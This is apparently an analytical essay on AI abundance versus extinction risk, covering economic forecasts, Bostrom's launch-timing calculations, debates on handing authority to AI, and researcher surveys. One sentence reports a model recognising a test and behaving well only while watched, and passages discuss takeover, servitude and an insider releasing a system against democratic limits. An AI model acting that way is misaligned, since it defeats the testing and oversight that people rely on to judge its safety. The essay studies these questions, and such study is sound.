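AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, where few of these obstacles exist. A mathematician needs no laboratory or volunteers, and a computer can check a proof. During 2026 AI solved several famous problems that had been open for decades, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. These results fulfil Altman's prediction of new insights in 2026 and refute the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly AI could cure a disease, because biology depends on experiments.

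One example from biology is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, though a narrow tool in a narrow field. Knowing a protein's shape can help scientists design a drug, but they still have to test the drug on people.

Treatment has changed more slowly. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a trial that began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe for new acne patients without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first for the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

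The contrast illustrates Amodei's point about institutions, but it does not measure how good AI is at medicine, because proving a theorem and prescribing a cream are very different tasks. A wrong prescription can harm someone straight away, whereas nobody gets hurt while mathematicians wait to check a proof, and regulators want evidence before they relax the rules. The Utah pilot shows how they might do so, by reducing supervision as the record grows. But 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare mistake. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be about 61%.

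None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, because even if powerful AI had arrived at the start of 2026, the results he predicts would be due between 2031 and 2036. Whether it has arrived is also debatable. Current AI can prove unsolved theorems, which is part of his definition, but agents of the same generation lost money when Andon Labs tested them with real businesses.

### How much the economy might grow

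Economists' forecasts differ enormously, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much human work AI can do.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. AI could be applied to about 20% of tasks, and he expected companies to find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving at 14.4% of a task's total cost. The result is a 0.66% gain over the whole decade in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

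AI has improved greatly since Acemoglu collected his figures, so his inputs are probably too low. But even if companies used AI for every task in his 20%, and saved twice as much on each, the gain would still be below 6% over ten years. His result depends mostly on the other 80% of tasks staying as they are. He also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought this unlikely to have large effects within a decade, whereas Amodei expects that it will.

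Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to write *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the opposite assumption in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), that AI could replace people in nearly all work. They found economic growth of around 30% a year plausible, although they did not think anyone should be confident of it. In an ordinary economy, there are eventually too few people to operate extra machines. If machines can do people's work, a richer economy can build more workers. Those workers also do research, which makes each worker more productive.

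Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of AI workers and machines takes ten years to double at first, and that each doubling supports enough research to make every machine 25% more productive. The second doubling then takes eight years, the third takes 6.4, and the seventh takes about 2.6, or roughly 30% growth a year. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years. That can't happen, because land, energy or raw materials would run short first. The model is useful for showing why growth might accelerate, but not for predicting where it would stop.

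*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) describes a middle case in which even a few essential tasks that still need people limit growth, however cheap everything else becomes. Similarly, the slow half of the ten-step project soon took up nearly all of the time.

The latest American figures do not show explosive growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are noisy, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Over the full year, the increase was 2.4%. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. At 2.4% a year, output per hour doubles in about 29 years,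 compared with less than three years at 30%.

Growth has increased since 2019 by more than Acemoglu expected AI to add, but this does not refute him, because the increase began before companies had much AI to use and the bureau does not attribute it to any cause. Optimists can reply that major technologies take time to have much effect. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange production around them. Output figures also may not capture a discovery's main benefits. A cheap cure for a disease might even reduce measured output at first, if hospitals had been charging a lot to treat it. The data show that AI has not yet caused explosive growth, but they cannot show whether it will.

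### Who receives the gains

A richer economy doesn't automatically make most people richer. The bureau also found that workers received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4%, but hourly pay and benefits rose only 0.7% after inflation. Workers' share began to fall long before generative AI, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

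The evidence on jobs is similarly ambiguous. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic suggested it would. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that companies are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off.

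AI is only a possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The main office-based industries began losing jobs in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may be prolonging it. There is more direct evidence of AI's effect in industries that use it widely, where the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. Those industries may differ in other ways too, including how much they hired during the pandemic.

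Amodei expects AI to help workers at first. If AI does 90% of a job, he argues, people become much more productive at the other 10%, and that part grows until it employs almost everyone. Whether this happens depends on demand. Suppose AI lets each translator handle ten times as many pages. If customers want ten times as many pages at the new price, every translator keeps a job. If they want only three times as many, seven translators in ten have to find other work.

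Amodei thinks that in the long run AI will become so good and cheap that this argument no longer applies, and society will need a new way of organising the economy. He mentions a universal basic income but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. Altman expects the world to get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes using the revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as care and education.

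These policies would need political support, and people might have less power to demand them. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, and strikes are useless if nobody needs the strikers' labour. Optimists can point out that European aristocrats lost much of their power during the industrial revolution and still ended up with better medicine and more comforts than their ancestors. But many aristocrats owned land and shares, which most workers don't have.

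Poor countries face a harder version of the problem, because AI might replace the factory work through which other countries became rich. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In his dream scenario, growth of 20% a year over the same period raises sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's level when he wrote, around $13,000. At that rate, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the claim is roughly right for ten years but not for five. The claim also leaves out population growth, which at 2.5% a year would lower the ten-year figure to about $9,700.

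### Purpose and the false utopia

Even if everyone received a generous share, people might still wonder what to do with themselves. Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games, although neither produces anything of economic value. He thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships. Altman says that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many of today's jobs fake, although the people who do them find them important.

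Bostrom thinks that in a solved world people would lose their jobs, and many hobbies would lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. A robot might even look after children better than their parents could.

Bostrom offers several answers in *Deep Utopia*. People could have far more pleasure and richer experiences than they do now. They could also do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that only their own efforts can achieve, such as reaching a summit on foot, where a helicopter would be no help. Other people can also provide a purpose. For example, a friend may want you to sing at her wedding, even if someone else would sing better.

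These answers work well for games, art and friendship, but they are less convincing for someone who finds meaning in being needed. A doctor who has spent her life saving patients can't replace that by climbing mountains. That loss is real, but it does not seem to be a good reason to reject a cure for cancer, since few people would want the disease to continue so that oncologists had work.

The false utopia that Bostrom described in 2003 is more worrying because people in it permanently lose something essential. Suppose, for example, that everyone takes a treatment that removes grief, and everyone reports being happier. A generation later, people no longer form the attachments that used to make them grieve, and they do not miss such attachments because they have never known them. A happiness survey would not detect the loss. If the loss was serious enough and nobody could or would undo it,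 this would be an existential catastrophe, even though everyone was healthy and content.

Both Amodei and Altman expect society to learn by trial and error. That works only if people can recognise a mistake and reverse it, and in a false utopia they may be unable to do either. It would help if communities changed at different speeds, so that people could compare the results. Amodei worries that people who refuse the benefits of AI might become an underclass, although he thinks it would be wrong to force them to accept these benefits. But only the people who refused the treatment for grief could tell the others what they had lost.

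### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether a good future would leave people in charge. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

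Supporters of handing decisions over to AI argue first from safety. If AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, they say, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. They compare this to driving, which they say people ought to do much less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. All three companies sell AI, so each has a commercial reason to present its own vision as the attractive one.

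Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI must remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by its reporting.

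Amodei's 2024 essay contains passages that both sides can quote. Mills cites one about an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for. Amodei presents this as one of several possibilities and says that all of them have plenty of problems. He also writes that governments should not turn over their economic policy to an AI, but he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" that help poor countries grow.

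This distinction is hard to apply. Setting a tax rate, for example, is both a task for a finance minister and a way of governing. A country could hand such tasks to an AI one at a time, each for a good reason, until its elected leaders had little left to decide. They might keep the legal right to overrule the AI but no longer understand the economy well enough to use that right. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

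Two people could agree on every prediction about such a country and still disagree about whether it is a utopia. Someone who cares most about health and comfort might want to live there, while someone who cares most about self-government might see a dystopia even if the AI never made a mistake. Elon Musk has said that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, and a well-kept Labrador has food, medical care and affection but no say in how it lives. Better accident statistics cannot settle this disagreement because they only measure how well the AI performs.

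It does not divide the companies neatly either. Mills reports that Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. If an AI that approved new drugs by itself would save 10,000 lives a year, voters would have to decide whether keeping the final decision in human hands was worth those lives.

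## Calculations that weigh abundance against extinction

Superintelligence might end ageing, and it might also kill everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares these outcomes in one calculation, which counts abundance as extra years of life and catastrophe as the chance of losing the years people have left.

Critics of fast AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient with advanced heart disease runs a small risk of dying each day without the operation and a much larger risk during it, but may live for many more years if it succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does, and argues that humanity's present condition isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die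 every day.

"Everyone dies" means different things in these two claims, because people who die one at a time usually leave others behind, while an extinction leaves nobody. Bostrom ignores this difference in his calculation because he adopts a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on particular people, here those already alive.

### The first sum

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if a launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

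Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the utopian assumption. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would leave the average person about 120 years, which gives 67%. Better lives have a similar effect to longer ones, so 60 years of life twice as good as it is now would also give 67%.

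Another assumption is that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Applying Bostrom's formulas to several lifespans gives these limits:

| Average years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk that is worth taking, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate |
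|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 120 | 67% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 45% |

Even without discounting, an average can be misleading. If a launch has a 90% chance of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after it is still 140 years, more than three times the present figure.

### How long to wait

Developers can usually delay launching a superintelligence rather than give it up entirely, and safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. But some people who would have benefited from the launch will die before it happens.

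Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, but about 2.5% of people die during that year. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to 0.975 × 55%, or nearly 54%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is 10%, another year lowers it only to 9%, and the person's chance falls from 90% to 0.975 × 91%, or less than 89%, so it is better to launch.

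Bostrom derives a general formula for the best delay in years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the continuous rate at which it shrinks, m₀ is the yearly risk of death before a launch (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). When the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

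The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If the risk halves every year, a few years are enough to make it small. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that a person with a limited life left may do better to take a 50% risk now. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a successful launch that would bring 1,400 years of life:

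| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now |
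| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |

When the risk is 50% and never falls, adding a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. Making life twice as good changes it back to launching now. No experiment can determine which discount rate is right, because the rate expresses how much someone cares about the future.

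Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though their life expectancy would be the same. Bostrom therefore adds a moderate aversion to such gambles, based on research in health economics, to the model with discounting and better lives. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk that everyone dies is then still 20.6%.

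### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. He reasons that researchers can learn more about safety from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors, and can use the system to help with the safety work.

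In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for just under four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% at the start, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is the combined length of the two periods of fastest progress.

If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now. At the rates Bostrom assumes, the risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% on the slower schedule. People now alive gain more from the earlier date than they lose from the extra risk. The result could easily be different for anyone who also cares about what happens after their death.

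Testing could help a developer choose when to launch. Bostrom models a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is and runs repeated tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, good results allow an earlier launch, and the average risk rises slightly. The model does not allow for a dangerous system that recognises the tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test, and behaves well only while they last.

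Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance abruptly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to pause, since that pause would end when a competitor caught up. But he thinks the leaders are now only a few months ahead, which is much shorter than many of the delays in his tables.

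One reader replied that most of these are dangers of a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop research on hardware and algorithms. That is true of several of them, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

### When the payoff is wealth

Bostrom's results depend on superintelligence making lives much longer. If it instead made people richer without extending their lives much, the acceptable risk would depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For example, a second car usually matters less to its owner than the first, and a tenth hardly matters.

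The economist Charles Jones examined this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction in any year. The risk accumulates, so if it were 2% a year, running the AI for ten years would carry a total risk of about 18%. Jones found that the best length of time depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

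As a simplified example, suppose that a year of life at today's level of consumption is worth 5 points and being dead is worth 0. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer, a year might be worth 5 + ln(c) points. If it loses value quickly, a year might be worth 5 + 1 − 1/c. A small increase from today's consumption is worth about the same in both cases, but a large increase is worth much more in the first.

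| Increase in consumption | Acceptable risk if its value falls slowly | Acceptable risk if its value falls quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 58% | 17% |

When extra consumption loses value quickly, no amount of it can add more than 1 point to a life already worth 5. The acceptable risk of extinction therefore never exceeds one in six, however rich people become. Two people who agree on how rich AI would make the world and how dangerous it would be could still disagree about whether to build it if they value extra consumption differently.

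Jones also found that people could accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI reduced deaths from other causes. In the example, doubling lifespans without increasing consumption would justify a 50% risk, whichever formula is right, because extra years of life are a much closer substitute for the years at stake than extra consumption is. The utopian promise of long life therefore justifies more risk than the promise of wealth.

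Tom Houlden (2024) made the choice less stark by extending Jones's model to include growth from sources other than AI and progress on safety during a pause. Both tend to strengthen the case for patience, since people who are getting richer anyway have less to gain from a gamble. An older argument favours moving faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity is in a dangerous period, able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period, even if it raised the danger for a while.

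### Objections to counting only the living

Many of Bostrom's critics object less to his arithmetic than to what he leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom has influenced his views on AI as much as almost anyone, but that he finds the conclusion of Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He points out that Bostrom became known for arguing that the welfare of vast future populations matters, yet leaves those populations out of this paper.

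In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In the comments on the paper, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view overall. He thinks it may still deserve some weight in a more complex morality, so its implications are worth working out.

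Häggström thinks the disclaimer is a way to avoid blame, because Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying he was only working out the consequences of an assumption. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, predicted in the comments that people would use the paper, including its comparison with surgery, as a vague argument for speed. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduced the paper by reprinting its abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not that Bostrom doesn't endorse it overall.

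The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A surgeon asks the patient first and risks only that patient's life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström thinks the company should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can analyse the risks to inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result without consent.

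The acceptable risk also differs from person to person. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain from it at any risk of extinction below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would make the best launch date earlier.

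That argument assumes the worst off would share in the benefits. A reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and an extinction risk of more than about one in 78,000 would outweigh the gain. If a tenth of humanity got the longer life, the average would rise to 176 years and the acceptable risk to 77%, but the other nine-tenths would bear that risk without any benefit.

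Another reader objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, because a few people might keep control of a superintelligence and use it to hold everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom's calculation counts only death as a failure, so 1,400 years of servitude would count as a success unless someone gave those years a negative value.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Most people care about more than how long they will live. Kulveit gave the examples of wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered family ties and thought they might roughly cancel out, because parents may prefer a later launch for their children's sake and children an earlier one for their parents' sake.

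This reply works for relatives who are alive now, but not for a wish that humanity should continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested imagining that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. If only the welfare of people now alive counts, there is little reason to object, except that some of them would be sad about it.

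Bostrom answered that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He pointed to the debts they leave to later generations. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said that this is very different from not caring whether they exist at all.

Even a modest concern for the future changes the results substantially. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction falls from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years in the rerun. If safety research makes no progress, however,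 the sacrifice does not improve humanity's chance of survival.

The same concern explains an odd feature of the first calculation, which treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Bostrom notes that the risk can represent either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that does. A reader argued that most people would find the certain deaths horrifying, but that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

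Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction might matter to someone deciding whether to permit a launch, but it is a weaker defence for the company that carries one out.

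### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted people who do not yet exist. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay wastes a huge number of possible lives. He still concluded that people who want to maximise total happiness should put safety before speed.

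Reducing the risk of extinction can matter more than reaching abundance sooner because the future could be very long. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of what it could achieve. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add, on average, a hundredth of that total, which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

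But waiting has risks of its own, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose again that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving both if the launch comes after about 29 years, when the risk from superintelligence is just under 1%. The best delay was 8 months when only the lifespans of living people counted. If the other dangers came to 1% a year, the best delay would be about 8 years. Counting future generations therefore favours a longer delay, but its length depends on the yearly risk from other dangers, which is also unknown.

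Critics say this view can make living people count for almost nothing. One commenter who supports faster development called it "a ghastly moral stance", because it treats the interests of billions of real people as a rounding error beside those of 10²³ imagined ones. He thinks the risk from AI is low, so his argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's more extreme numbers. But others had told him that even a low risk was too high because so many future lives were at stake.

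### Whether the future has to be human

*Total utilitarianism* holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever experiences it, so that wellbeing need not be human. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that this view could lead some people at AI companies to accept human extinction.

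Hendrycks argues that if AIs could have experiences, they might get far more pleasure than people from the same amount of energy. The greatest total pleasure could then come from filling the universe with happy AIs and leaving nothing for humans. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman consider a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee that share. If a universe of happy AIs contained a thousand times as much wellbeing as a human one, a strict total utilitarian would give up a guaranteed human future for any chance above one in a thousand of the AI universe.

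Hendrycks says that perhaps none of these employees would endorse human extinction, but he worries about less obvious choices. For example, if voters decided to limit the power of AI permanently, an employee who thought the limit would sacrifice an immense amount of happiness might release a system to prevent it. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally better. The estimate is one researcher's impression, and it does not show that any of those people would act on the belief.

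Commenters on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum discussion of the essay, replied that a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. AIs might have no experiences, or mostly bad ones. A misaligned superintelligence would also be unlikely to create the happy universe that Hendrycks describes, because it would pursue some other goal. A universe full of paperclips would contain no happiness, so a total utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to fear the paperclip maximiser.

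These replies give reasons to think the danger is less likely, but they do not rule it out, because they depend on assumptions about AI minds that could be wrong. One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects equal concern for all beings because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks's stronger argument is the political one that, even if total utilitarianism were true, most people do not believe it, and a few employees would be staking everyone's lives on it.

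The person-affecting view avoids this danger because it gives no weight to AIs that don't yet exist. But it can justify a large risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives, a trade-off that total utilitarians would usually reject.

### Calculating with guesses

Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year lifespan "somewhat arbitrarily" and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. One reader objected that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch the best choice in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that this is not true of his fuller models, and the arithmetic supports him. At a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%, so the assumed lifespan matters much less than the choice of discount rate.

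The guesses about danger matter more. If the risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future, someone who puts the current risk at 5% should launch now, while someone who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years. Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling either. Test results such as the drop in overreaching between two OpenAI models do not help much, because no known method converts them into a yearly fall in extinction risk.

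Bostrom also says little about how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, although he accepts that this could justify a much longer wait. In one scenario, the death rate falls to his post-launch level as soon as superintelligence becomes possible, before anyone launches it. With a starting risk of 50% and a 3% discount rate, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a 1.5% discount rate, it is 14.9 years. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so readers cannot tell how much weight to give these longer pauses.

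Even models built on guesses can help identify bad arguments. A person who cares only about their own lifespan might gain from superintelligence despite a noticeable risk of extinction, so such a risk does not make it a bad bet for everyone. On Bostrom's own assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people now alive should wait 9.4 years, even though nearly 600 million people would die in that time at a rate of 170,000 a day. The daily death toll therefore does not prove that the world should hurry.

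## Surveys, probability estimates and tests of how the two pictures persuade

Bostrom's best date for launching superintelligence changes by years depending on whether the initial risk of extinction is 5% or 50%. Nobody has measured that risk, so people who want a number usually take one from a survey of specialists.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

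The survey asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad, so the typical researcher thought both pictures of superintelligence unlikely.

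Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

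| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. It was higher, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could therefore report the survey's risk estimate as 5%, 10% or 19% without misquoting it.

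Wording can affect estimates far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the same kind of risk in different ways. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

The researchers' forecasts about their own field are also inconsistent. Their combined answers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Extinction also depends on politics and war, and there is no reason to think AI researchers are better at forecasting those.

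Respondents accepted the part of the paperclip story about a badly specified goal more readily than the part about seizing resources. The survey included a summary of Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI would carry out people's requests to the letter and miss what they wanted, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely.

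The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), compares these results with a survey from 2016. Over the seven years between the surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has regularly questioned a panel about AI. The panel consists of members of the public, "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

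In mid-2026 the panel considered both pictures. The institute asked what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and what would happen if it was rapid, producing AI that matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks. The risks are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the benefits are in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These are the median expert's answers:

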